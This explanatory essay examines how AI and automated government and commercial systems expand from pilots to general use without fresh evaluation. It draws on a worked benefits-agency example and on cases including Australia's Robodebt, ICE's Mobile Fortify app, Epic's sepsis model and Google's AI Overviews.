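# When AI pilots become production systems without fresh evaluation

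## What a pilot is, and what its approval covers

A pilot uses a system on real cases, limited in scale and time, to learn whether an organisation should use it more widely. A production system is one that an organisation relies on for its ordinary work, with no planned end. Organisations that adopt artificial intelligence (AI) often begin with a pilot and hope to finish with a production system. In some cases, somebody approves a small trial, it goes well enough, and a year later the whole organisation depends on a system that nobody has tested under the conditions in which it now runs.

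US federal agencies will face many such decisions. They reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025 to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees them, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Of the uses whose stage is known, nearly 60% are still being piloted, developed or purchased, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

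The scope of an assessment means the users, affected people, purposes, settings and degree of autonomy that it covered. Fresh evaluation means new testing of the system as it will run after expansion, rather than reuse of the pilot's results. It provides evidence for re-authorisation, which is a new decision, by someone with the authority to refuse, that a changed or expanded system may operate.

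### Pilots, laboratory tests and phased launches

In a pilot, staff use the system for real work and its answers can affect people's income or treatment, whereas a laboratory test uses prepared cases and has no such consequences. The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, separates three levels of testing: model testing to confirm claimed capabilities, red teaming to put an application under stress, and field testing to see how people engage with AI in regular use. Field testing comes closest to a pilot, but when NIST (2025) reported on the first run of all three, the evidence consisted of expert annotators' judgements and human testers' perceptions.

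A phased launch is harder to tell from a pilot, because in both cases outsiders see a few offices start first and the rest follow. Jowell (2003), in *Trying It Out*, a review of government pilots for the UK Cabinet Office, found officials using the word "pilot" for schemes whose content and delivery ministers had already fixed, while some genuine trials had names like "pathfinder" and "trailblazer". Jowell wanted to reserve "pilot" for rigorous early evaluation of a policy that is still open to adjustment, and he thought piloting a settled policy was redundant. For an AI project, it is therefore useful to ask what result would have stopped the expansion. If the organisation had already signed the contract for every office, probably no result would have. Starting in a few offices may still be a sensible way to find faults, but it cannot justify the decision to launch.

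Official labels do not clearly separate pilots from deployed systems. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies mark each use as pre-deployment, pilot, deployed or retired. A pilot is a use in a limited test capacity, and a deployed use is one that an agency actively authorises or employs to support its functions. A pilot on real cases fits both descriptions, so the agency's choice of label can affect which requirements apply. Agencies must answer questions about testing, impact assessment and monitoring only for fully deployed uses with a high impact on people, and pilots that stay small, short and centrally tracked are exempt from the full federal risk requirements (Langevin, *Who Governs Government AI?*, 2026).

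### Why organisations run pilots

No laboratory test will reveal whether staff find a tool too slow, don't trust it, or have no time for the extra step it adds. The Australian Treasury's *Evaluating pilot programs* (2025) gives four reasons to run a pilot: to understand implementation, find evidence of outcomes, test feasibility and decide whether to scale up.

A pilot also lets an organisation back out cheaply. The US Department of Veterans Affairs tried a system called SoKat, which read veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thinking. Officials retired it in January 2023, before it entered production, because it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify its cost, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. Jowell, who described pilots as insurance policies,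 would count that as a success because he thought a pilot that exposes a flaw has done its job. Without pilots, an organisation would have to either refuse a new system or buy it for everybody on the strength of the supplier's demonstration and then discover the faults in all its offices at once.

A pilot takes time, and Brookings observes that AI now changes so fast that a better system may overtake a pilot before the pilot reaches scale. This is a reason to keep pilots short, and equally a reason not to rely on a pilot's results when the system going into general use is different from the one tested. Running a pilot also doesn't guarantee that anybody evaluates it. In *The Unexamined Multi-Billion Dollar Business*, Patton (2015) looked at pilot projects set up by Congress and US state legislatures and found few required methods for vetting them beforehand and even fewer for assessing their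 results.

### The limited claim

An evaluation supports a claim about the results one version of a system had when particular people used it on particular cases with particular safeguards. Drug regulators already think in these terms. *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft from the US Food and Drug Administration, defines a model's credibility as trust in its performance for one "context of use", meaning its specific role and scope. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly treats a single experiment on people working with AI as informative about "a specific configuration", and recommends that researchers state what further evidence would extend the finding.

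Take an imaginary benefits agency that tries out an assistant in one office. The assistant reads an application and its supporting documents, drafts the decision letter, and adds a warning where the income on the form does not match the documents. At the end of the pilot, a senior reviewer goes through every file again. An honest statement of the result would run like this:

Between January and March, twelve caseworkers at the Northfield office used version 2.3 of the assistant on 1,000 new housing benefit claims from single adults. All twelve were trained volunteers. A caseworker checked every draft against the file before sending it. Forty drafts contained an error that would have changed the award. Caseworkers corrected 38 of these, and two wrong decisions reached claimants.

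By the time this result reaches a board meeting, it may have become "the assistant is 96% accurate" or "99.8% of decisions were right". The second figure describes the assistant together with twelve attentive people, not the assistant alone.

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) shares with other recent work on evaluation the premise that larger claims need more evidence. It focuses on how a chain of inferences can fail even when every study in it is right about what it measured. Suppose the supplier has shown that the system's errors are mostly misread payslips, and the agency has shown that caseworkers catch most errors in drafts. These findings don't establish that caseworkers catch misread payslips, because caseworkers may be better at spotting a wrong legal rule than a wrong digit.

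The warnings need a separate count, and four terms that recur in any discussion of alerts. The reviewer's second look at the 1,000 files gave these figures:

| | Income did not match | Income matched | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| No warning | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A false positive is an alert or adverse finding where nothing was wrong. There were 45, and each meant a claimant waiting for money while the office asked for papers it did not need. A false negative is a case where something was wrong but no alert came. There were 20, and the agency knows about them only because the reviewer also opened the files without alerts. Precision is the share of a system's alerts that are correct, here 80 out of 125, or 64%. The base rate is the share of examined cases that have the problem being looked for, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Precision depends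 on the base rate, so it will drop in an office where mismatches are rarer, even if the software behaves as before.

### Five kinds of growth, and a change of model

The agency is pleased with the pilot and wants to expand it. It can do so in at least five ways, and in each one a different phrase of the claim no longer applies.

It can add users. The twelve caseworkers volunteered and had training. The next three hundred will include people who never asked for the assistant and have twice the caseload, and no one knows whether they would also catch 38 out of 40 errors.

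The people affected can change while the users stay the same. Northfield's pilot covered single adults, but families and the self-employed have more complicated incomes and different documents. Jowell warned that starting a policy with one subgroup assumes that what works for that subgroup will work the same way for others.

A new purpose is easy to overlook because the software may not change. A manager notices that the income warnings look like a list of possible frauds and passes them to the investigators. A warning that led to a letter asking for a payslip in the pilot can now lead to an investigation, although 45 of the 125 people on the list did nothing wrong.

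New settings bring different scanners, case-management software and local habits. The Australian Treasury distinguishes expansion, which reaches more people in similar settings, from adaptation, which changes the approach for different ones. It can be hard to know in advance which of the two is happening. J-PAL, a research network that evaluates anti-poverty programmes, warns in *Scaling up an evaluated pilot* that context can differ in important ways even within one country or state. The Home Office judged three pilots of Drug Treatment and Testing Orders, a sentence for offenders who steal to pay for drugs, successful in England and Wales. The Scottish Executive still ran its own pilots in Glasgow and Fife, and the evaluation found a shortage of suitable treatment facilities in some areas.

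Finally, the agency can reduce human checking. In the example, two wrong decisions per 1,000 reached claimants when a caseworker read every draft. If drafts go out unread, 40 per 1,000 reach them, with the same software. Checking can also decline without an official change. After several hundred good drafts, a caseworker may begin to skim, even though the manual still requires checking. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) assigns suppliers the burden of providing evidence of capabilities and known limitations, and assigns the organisation using the system the burden of justifying that this evidence applies locally and to its actual decision policy. That division fits this case because the supplier cannot know whether Northfield's caseworkers have started skimming.

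The supplier can also change the system while the agency does nothing. Many assistants run on a language model that the supplier hosts or rents from another company, and the supplier may replace that model with a newer one. The screen looks the same, and the product's version number may not change, since it can refer to the surrounding software rather than the model. The new model may well be better on average and still make mistakes on housing claims that the old one never made and that caseworkers have not learned to look for. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists model updates among the threats to a study and recommends holding the model fixed, or "pinning" the version. Where pinning is impossible, the remaining option is to test again. Officials at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole US government, told GAO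 that they run a set of tests over time on the models on their shared chatbot platform, partly to see whether new versions justify their often much higher prices.

Designers can close some of the gap between trial and general use when they plan a pilot. Innovations for Poverty Action (2025), a research organisation, recommends selecting places and participants that closely match the population a programme will eventually serve. If Northfield had included some families and some reluctant caseworkers, its pilot would have supported a broader claim from the start.

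### Routes from trial to general use

A pilot can be expanded by a formal decision, in which someone compares the evidence with the proposed scope and approves or rejects the expansion. Fresh evaluation is most likely on this route, though timetables can still undermine it. In Scotland, interim findings on the drug orders were encouraging, and a phased national roll-out began in September 2001, before the final evaluation appeared in 2002. Jowell's review attributes the early start partly to political pressure and partly to the earlier roll-out in England and Wales.

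A pilot can also become a production system through repeated extensions. The end date arrives, staff have come to like the tool, and the project team asks for six more months, then another six. No single extension looks big enough to require a new test. Ordinary contract renewals can work the same way. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency used a model that assessed storm and flood damage from aerial images. Agency officials had found that the model had difficulty distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected accuracy problems in regions unlike those in its training images. GAO found that they did not document what they had told the supplier about improving the model, and that the agency kept the supplier on for another twelve months. By February 2026 the agency had retired the system.

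A pilot can also grow without anyone deciding to expand it. A colleague in the next office asks for a login, or a team leader tries the assistant on appeals. General-purpose chatbots make this especially easy because an employee who already has one can start a new use by typing a new request. More than three quarters of large federal agencies reported giving at least one major chatbot to 10,000 employees or more in 2025, an OMB official said, according to FedScoop.

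The US Department of Defense can use special agreements, largely outside the normal procurement rules, to pay for research and prototyping and then to buy the prototype through a follow-on production contract. These agreements are attractive because ordinary contracts can be slow. Leaders at Veterans Affairs told GAO that one can take two years to award. But a prototype that met its terms has been tested only against those terms, which may not have covered the conditions of production. The supplier may also change between prototype and production. Among the federal uses that disclose who built them, Brookings found contractors involved in 72% of those fully deployed, while projects not yet deployed split about evenly between contractors and in-house teams. Brookings suggests, as one possible explanation, that agencies can build prototypes themselves but need outside suppliers to run them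 at scale. If so, some agencies are deploying a different system from the one they piloted.

The last route may involve no pilot by the organisation. A supplier adds an AI feature to software that the customer already uses, or includes it in a purchase made for other reasons, and the feature is on unless somebody turns it off. GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance and got a chatbot with it, which the supplier had offered as an extra and the agency's requirements had not called for. OMB requires agencies to list AI built into other software, so somebody has to notice that the feature is there, but they can do that without testing it.

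## How public pilots outgrow their approval

A public trial has become permanent once an agency relies on it for ordinary work and nobody has to decide, by a fixed date, whether it will continue. Agencies rarely announce this, so an auditor usually has to compare when evidence arrived with when the system reached more people. Auditors can do this in unusual detail for Australia's Robodebt scheme, because the government had to give a Royal Commission more than 958,000 documents. Far less is public about Mobile Fortify, a face-recognition app that US immigration officers use on the street, but official records show that officers were using it before its safeguards were complete.

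### Robodebt

Robodebt was rule-based automation and used no machine learning. Australia's Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through a programme called Centrelink, had for years compared the income people on benefits declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. This turned up roughly 300,000 mismatches a year, according to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman. Staff investigated the roughly 20,000 that looked most serious. An officer read the file, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to produce payroll records.

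The new scheme removed most of that work. Software sent the person a letter, and the person had to explain the mismatch online. If the person gave no explanation or only confirmed the employer's total, the software divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given, often the whole financial year, and treated the result as the person's income in each fortnight. But the law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight.

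Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year, loses her job, and claims benefit for the other 13. She correctly declares that she earned nothing while on benefit. Her employer reports A$13,000 and gives the whole year as the period of employment. Averaged over the year, that is A$500 a fortnight. If this is more than she could earn without losing benefit, the software raises a debt, although she owes nothing. The method is reliable only for people whose pay was steady throughout the period, and many people who move on and off benefits do not have steady pay.

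Officials had evidence of the problem before anyone approved the scheme. In 2014 staff compared debts calculated by averaging with debts calculated by hand, and just over 95% differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That year, lawyers at a second department, Social Services, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. On 20 February 2015 Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services, signed a briefing that still mentioned a need to change the law. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee on 25 March did not mention averaging and assured ministers that the way of assessing income would stay the same. The Commission concluded that the proposal was likely to mislead ministers who did not know its history. Cabinet therefore approved a scheme that differed in its most important feature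 from the one officials later ran.

In the May 2015 budget, the government counted on a package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, most of it from the Robodebt scheme, according to the Royal Commission's overview in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023). The Commission dates the pilot to May and June 2015, so the department was still testing the scheme after the government had announced the savings. Glenn places the pilot before government approval, but if the Commission's dates are right, the pilot could not have informed Cabinet's decision.

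| Stage | Cases | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier practice | About 20,000 a year | Officers, who could question employers |
| Pilot, May–June 2015 | 1,000 people, then 1,600 | Staff applying the new rules by hand |
| Manual programme, from July 2015 | 100,000 mismatches | Staff applying the new rules by hand |
| Limited online release, from July 2016 | About 1,000 people | Mostly software |
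| Full online release, from September 2016 | 20,000 letters a week | Mostly software |

The pilot could not test the online system, which did not exist yet. It did show that about 60% of the people who would receive the letters never responded to the department's attempts to reach them, far more than the budget had assumed. This mattered because, under the new rules, failing to respond led to averaging.

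Glenn reports that 69.6% of the pilot's reviews produced a debt, worth A$2,546 on average, which a sponsor could easily present as a success. But only 40% of people replied. Assuming one review per person, even if everyone who replied had owed money, people who had not replied would account for the other 29.6 percentage points, or at least two in five of the pilot's debts.

Staff drafted a brief on these results for the secretary who headed the department. A November 2015 email recorded that a general manager had decided not to send it to her. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary, the Commission saw two possible explanations. The secretary might have heard the results orally and preferred not to have them in writing, or her staff might have been afraid to bring her bad news.

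By then the manual programme was well under way, but it too was a poor guide to the online system. Glenn gives two reasons. Everyone who responded under the manual programme had spoken to an officer, who could listen to an explanation and enter the right figures. The department had also started with its higher-risk cases, so the later cases probably included more mismatches that were not debts.

In September 2016 the department began sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as its staff had formerly investigated in a year. Nobody had properly evaluated the pilot or the manual programme. The software sometimes deleted income people had already declared, and when it failed to match an employer's name it could count the same wages twice. The department had postponed user testing of the recipients' screens until 2017. By 27 January of that year, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of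 those who had gone through the online system. According to the Commission's overview, as printed by Tasmanian Times, officials could have expected such a majority from the pilot's response rate.

Warnings came from inside and outside the government. In early 2016 a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, told her superiors that the process did not collect the information needed to investigate a mismatch properly. In December the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the minister about the errors that averaging was causing. Newspapers reported demonstrably wrong debts and the suicide of a young man. The Commission judged that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017, and that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it. Ministers made changes, including a manual step before averaging,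 but kept the scheme running. Most of the people it targeted had not yet been reviewed. In its later response to the Commission, the Australian Government cited 681,292 reviews from early 2017 onwards.

The department argued that nothing fundamental had changed. It said it had always matched income data, it used averaging only as a last resort, and about 80% of its letters ended in a debt. Critics called the remaining 20% an error rate, but Glenn rejected that label because manual investigations had also found no debt in about a fifth of cases. He was satisfied that the debts were accurate on the information the department held. However, the 80% figure could not show that the debts were real, because many came from averaging, the method whose accuracy was in question. The 2014 comparison did test that accuracy, by checking averaged debts against hand calculation.

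Glenn recommended a comprehensive evaluation before any further expansion, followed by a gradual rollout. But for more than two years, ministers cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful. The Commission later found that the two departments had deceived his office.

Litigation ended the scheme. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of a steady income. In November the government stopped relying on averaging alone. It later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people.

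A first class-action settlement, in 2021, provided about A$112 million. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a second, worth up to A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million is compensation. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) put the debts unlawfully asserted against about 433,000 people at A$1.763 billion or more. According to estimates before the court, the last individually assessed claimants will be paid by July 2028, thirteen years after the pilot.

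### Mobile Fortify

For Mobile Fortify, officials relied on approvals for other systems. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) supplied the app, which Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers use inside the country. An officer photographs a person's face, and the app searches for a match through a service that CBP runs for travellers. If it finds none, the officer can photograph the person's fingers for a fingerprint search. A match can show a name, a date of birth, family relationships, and possible citizenship or overstay status, according to Biometric Update's *ICE's use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight*. The government databases involved hold more than 1.2 billion face images, and officers have used them while detaining protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image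 Database* (2026).

CBP and ICE are part of the Department of Homeland Security, which screens new systems for privacy risks. The department then decides whether they need a full privacy impact assessment, which is a written analysis of a system's purpose, data, likely harms and safeguards. The two agencies' privacy officers found that Mobile Fortify needed one, and then found that existing documents were sufficient, including a 2019 assessment of an ICE enforcement database.

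EPIC (2025), a privacy organisation, objected in a letter with 24 other groups. The 2019 assessment covered people under investigation or subject to removal, but officers can point Mobile Fortify at anyone they meet. CBP keeps the photographs for 15 years, including those of US citizens and of people the app fails to match. EPIC dates the screening document to 12 May 2025, the month officers started using the app, while Biometric Update says officials completed it in February. Either way, the agencies considered privacy before or around the launch, but they relied on an assessment of a different group of people.

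The amount of checking also changed. When a face match at the border looks doubtful, CBP consults passports or other federal identity documents. EPIC cites press reports that ICE officers may treat a match as definitive proof of immigration status, even when other evidence contradicts it. A 2023 Homeland Security directive forbade officers to use face recognition as the sole basis for enforcement, and the groups asked whether it was still in force.

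There is little public evidence of actual errors by Mobile Fortify. *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026) recounts a report by the news site 404 Media that the app misidentified one woman twice during a raid. EPIC also mentions a US citizen whom officials wrongly thought they could deport on biometric evidence, but that report dates from April 2025, before the app's recorded first use. Neither case shows how often the app is wrong. To find out, an agency would need a count of scans, matches and later corrections, and it would need that count before telling officers to treat a match as conclusive.

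Homeland Security's inventory of AI uses, published in January 2026, listed Mobile Fortify as high-impact and in use since May 2025. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reported that after eight months of use, ICE was still working on its AI impact assessment and had yet to identify the app's potential effects. ICE had not finished the monitoring meant to detect violations of privacy and civil liberties. It also lacked an adequate fail-safe and a way for people to appeal. Mobile Fortify was not unusual, since by Hendrix's count more than 80% of the risk-management fields in the whole inventory appeared to be empty.

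Federal rules required agencies to have these safeguards in place by 3 April 2026 or stop using the system. But in June, Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues* still described Mobile Fortify as an app that ICE and CBP agents used. By the time Homeland Security published a revised inventory in July, it had generally filled in the risk sections for its high-impact systems, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).

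Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy organisation, asked what had been happening between April and July to the systems whose entries had been incomplete. A new entry in July doesn't show this, because ICE might have finished its assessment in March and been slow to publish, or written it in July for a system that had been running for over a year. The signed and dated assessment would show what happened, as would any written permission to continue past the deadline.

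Homeland Security did not respond to FedScoop's questions about either inventory, so its defence has to come from its own documents. The screening document cites immigration statutes as authority for the scans and says the app itself stores no records. That is true of the phone, but CBP's systems behind the app do store them. The agencies' strongest argument is that they gave officers a new way into existing databases and matching services rather than building new ones, and their privacy officers regarded the existing documents as enough. That argument might justify a faster version of an old task, but it doesn't address the people whom those documents never covered.

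### Pressures to expand

In both cases, officials had evidence in writing that the work was unfinished. They went ahead partly because of how governments announce and pay for projects.

Once a budget includes a project's savings, stopping the project leaves a gap that somebody has to fill. Robodebt's savings forecast depended on handling most cases online with little or no help from staff, so a pilot that recommended more human contact would have threatened the savings as well as the timetable. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the Commission thought the focus on promised savings meant that stopping was never an option. The forecast overestimated both the number and the size of the debts, and the department running Robodebt had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to answer enquiries about a system that was supposed to need few people.

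A launch date can have a similar effect. The Robodebt proposal set a start date of 1 July 2015, and the Commission found that officials concentrated on obstacles to meeting that date instead of examining the method. The pilot finished in June, the next stage began on time, and the brief on the results was still a draft in November. After a 2025 pilot of Elsa, an AI assistant for its staff, the US Food and Drug Administration set a deadline for using it across the agency. Once a deadline is announced, an employee who finds errors has to argue for missing it, when the sponsor should have to argue for going ahead.

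From 2016 to 2019, London's Metropolitan Police trialled live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Researchers from the University of Essex studied the matches independently. The force began using the technology operationally in 2020, before it had been tested in a laboratory. The later laboratory results may be a good reason to continue, and police elsewhere could consider them during the national expansion of 2025 and 2026. They cannot show that the 2020 decision was sound, because nobody had them at the time.

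Deadlines can also encourage evaluation. The April 2026 deadline for federal agencies applied to safeguards, not to a launch, and it is probably part of the reason Homeland Security revised its inventory mid-year. The deadline would have been more effective if systems without safeguards had stopped on 3 April.

Staff cuts weaken oversight as well as services. Hendrix describes Homeland Security's civil rights office, which the department had relied on for compliance, as severely diminished. According to Biometric Update, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body Congress created to examine security programmes, lost most of its capacity during the same period. An agency can then complete all its internal forms without anyone outside it having the time or power to question the answers.

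The evaluators often work for the sponsor. Human Services ran its own pilot, and one of its managers stopped the results from reaching more senior officials. At Homeland Security, officials of the agencies that use a system can decide that it is not high-impact, even if it belongs to a category that federal rules presume is high-impact. FedScoop found that by January 2026 they had done so for 46 active systems and had accepted 51 as high-impact. One of the 46 was ELITE, which helps ICE officers extract addresses from records and turn them into leads. The department's reason was that ELITE's output is only address data and is not the principal basis for a decision. That may be a correct reading of the rule, but a wrong address can still send officers to the wrong home.

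But independence alone would not have been enough. The Ombudsman did not answer to Human Services, yet he depended on the two departments for documents and explanations, and Human Services staff contributed a good deal to his report. He eventually obtained the 2014 legal advice, along with an explanation of why it no longer applied. The Commission found that explanation untrue. An outside evaluator therefore needs the original files and the right to interview the staff who do the work, such as Taylor, who could have told the Ombudsman what was going wrong.

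### Warning signs in the documents

An auditor can begin by asking how many people the system affected each week and how many cases each evaluation covered. The agency should be able to answer both questions. In September 2016, Robodebt sent more than five times as many letters in a week as there had been people in the pilot and the limited online release combined. A jump this large is a reason to look for a new evaluation dated before it.

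An auditor should also compare a system's official label with the date work began. Homeland Security listed an ICE translation tool as not yet deployed in January 2026, but its July inventory gave June 2025 as the starting date. In January it also described a Coast Guard system for spotting people in the water as a pilot, although the system had been operational since September 2024. FedScoop found that ICE's licence-plate tool, operational since September 2025, was listed as a pilot again in July 2026, and the entries on its safeguards disappeared. Small, short pilots are exempt from the full federal requirements, so when a system is relabelled as a pilot, an auditor should ask how its scale or duration was reduced.

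Lower risk ratings deserve the same scrutiny. CBP downgraded an identity tool for travellers in July without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguard entries it had previously completed. The department did explain why it downgraded another system, a database of visa applicants. It said that officers use the database for searching and that its output is not a principal basis for decisions. An outsider can test that explanation by looking at what officers do after a search.

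Earlier drafts of a proposal may show risks that the final version leaves out. In January 2015 Robodebt's officials removed every reference to averaging from a draft of the ministerial briefing, and later from the draft Cabinet proposal, but the method stayed the same. When a risk is removed from a document, there should be a record of the design change that eliminated it. If only the wording changed, the people who approved the final version probably did not know what they were approving. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that proposals of this kind include any legal advice on whether they need new legislation, and that departments document the assumptions and data behind forecast savings, which would let an auditor compare them with a pilot's results.

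Another sign is a document that never becomes final, such as the pilot brief. In August 2018 an outside law firm sent Social Services a draft advice that averaging was not permissible, and nobody had it finalised or acted on it. Human Services hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers to help improve the scheme and never took delivery of its critical report. The Commission proposed giving Social Services three months to either finalise a draft advice or record its reasons for not doing so. The same rule would suit pilot evaluations. Auditors can also check payments to consultants to find reports that nobody has mentioned.

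A low number of complaints is weak evidence of success. Human Services counted complaints from fewer than 1% of the people who received letters, while complaints to the Ombudsman were rising sharply. Glenn found that some people had raised concerns that the department did not record as complaints. Many had asked for a reassessment, and the department corrected the debt without counting a complaint. Corrections, reversals on appeal, long calls to the helpline and what front-line staff have written to their managers are better evidence.

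Any one of these signs may have an innocent explanation, such as inconsistent or mistaken inventory entries. The agency can remove most of the doubt by producing a dated re-authorisation that names the version of the system, the people it will affect and the evidence for expanding it. If it can produce only the original approval for the pilot, the trial has probably become permanent without anyone deciding it should.

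## How companies' trial products reach everyone

A company can usually put a trial product into general use without outside approval. The owner of a search engine, for example, can change it for a whole country whenever it chooses. By contrast, Robodebt had to go through a Cabinet committee, and Mobile Fortify at least had to pass a privacy screening.

Epic, Google, OpenAI and Zillow all tested their products before expanding them, but each still ran into a serious fault. Some faults appear only once very large numbers of people use a product, and companies in this position tend to say so in their defense. One way to judge whether this excuses a particular launch is to ask whether anyone could have found the fault beforehand with the people and data already available.

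### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes the software that many US hospitals use for patient records, released a model to predict sepsis. The model calculates a risk score between 0 and 100 from a patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

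The best-known independent test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), appeared three years later. It compared the model's predictions with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. The stays took place between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021), and sepsis occurred in 7% of them.

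The researchers, from the University of Michigan, reported an "area under the curve" of 0.63. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83 from studies at three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

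*Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, a 2026 review, reports that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, with a precision of 12%, at the threshold the Michigan team examined. In 1,000 hospital stays like these, about 70 patients would have sepsis. The model would flag 23 of them and miss 47, and staff would also get alerts for about 170 patients without sepsis.

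Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. One of the Michigan researchers replied that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that the two sides disagreed on what counts as sepsis and when it begins. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic had relied on billing codes, which the researcher considered too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. The timing matters because an alert is useful only if it arrives before staff have noticed the problem themselves. The first version of the model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics probably suspects an infection already, so a model can get credit for predicting something the doctor already knew.

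Any hospital with a competent data team could have discovered this on its own by running the model with the scores hidden from staff and counting the hits and misses. The Michigan researchers used past records from soon after the model's release. Each hospital would have had to do its own count, because results differ so much between hospitals. A 2023 study of nine hospitals found that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

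Epic released a second version in November 2022. Hospitals train it on their own past patients, and it uses a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it. Wide use again came before independent testing, as the first large independent test across several health systems was reported in February 2026. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) examined 227,091 hospital visits. This time the results supported Epic's figures, with an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported. The new version beat the old one on every measure at all four health systems.

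The four systems still got quite different results from it:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases with no usable score before onset | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

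If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The last row is included because the model needs a blood count to give a reliable score in a patient's first hour, and some hospitals get blood results faster than others. The area under the curve, the threshold and the precision all leave out those early cases, so they make the model look somewhat better than it would if they covered every patient with sepsis.

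The precision figures also count each visit once, while nurses have to deal with individual alerts. Wong and colleagues estimated that staff would handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. When they counted individual predictions instead of visits, the area under the curve was also lower, at 0.72 to 0.83 over the whole hospital stay. Many researchers evaluate such models by patient, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, so a hospital should check whether a published figure was calculated by patient or by prediction.

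Testing had become harder by then because hospitals depended on the alerts. Ideally, the 2026 researchers would have run both versions silently side by side, but the hospitals needed one of them for patient care. Alerts may also prompt doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, and the study's definition of sepsis relied partly on those orders, so using the model could have inflated its measured accuracy. The researchers found no sign of a large effect, since sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels. A hospital can avoid the problem by testing the model before switching on the alerts.

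### Google's search summaries

Google first offered AI-written summaries in its search results as an experiment that people had to opt into. In May 2024 it made them the default for users in the United States, under the name AI Overviews. People who had volunteered for the experiment had some reason to expect mistakes, but people using ordinary search may never have heard of it and now see a confidently worded paragraph above the usual links.

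Within about two weeks, people were sharing absurd answers. When asked how many rocks a person should eat, the system drew on a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website. It also repeated a forum joke about using glue to make cheese stick to pizza. McKay reports in *Google Acknowledges Flaws in AI Search Overviews, Promises Improvements* that some errors were more dangerous, including one about edible wild mushrooms.

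In its explanation, *AI Overviews*, Google said that before launch its staff had tried to provoke bad answers, evaluated samples of typical searches, and run the feature on a portion of live search traffic. Google said that the system rarely invents things outright because it builds its summaries from highly ranked web pages. Its errors come mostly from misunderstanding the question or the page, or from a lack of good pages. Practically nobody had asked about eating rocks before the screenshots spread, and hardly anyone had written seriously about it. Google added that many of the screenshots were fake, including some about smoking while pregnant and leaving dogs in cars.

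Google argued that no test matches having millions of people make searches that nobody has made before. This is a fair defence for the exact question about rocks, because a sample of typical searches leaves out strange ones by design. Some people were also trying to make the system fail, which they had less reason to do before it was famous.

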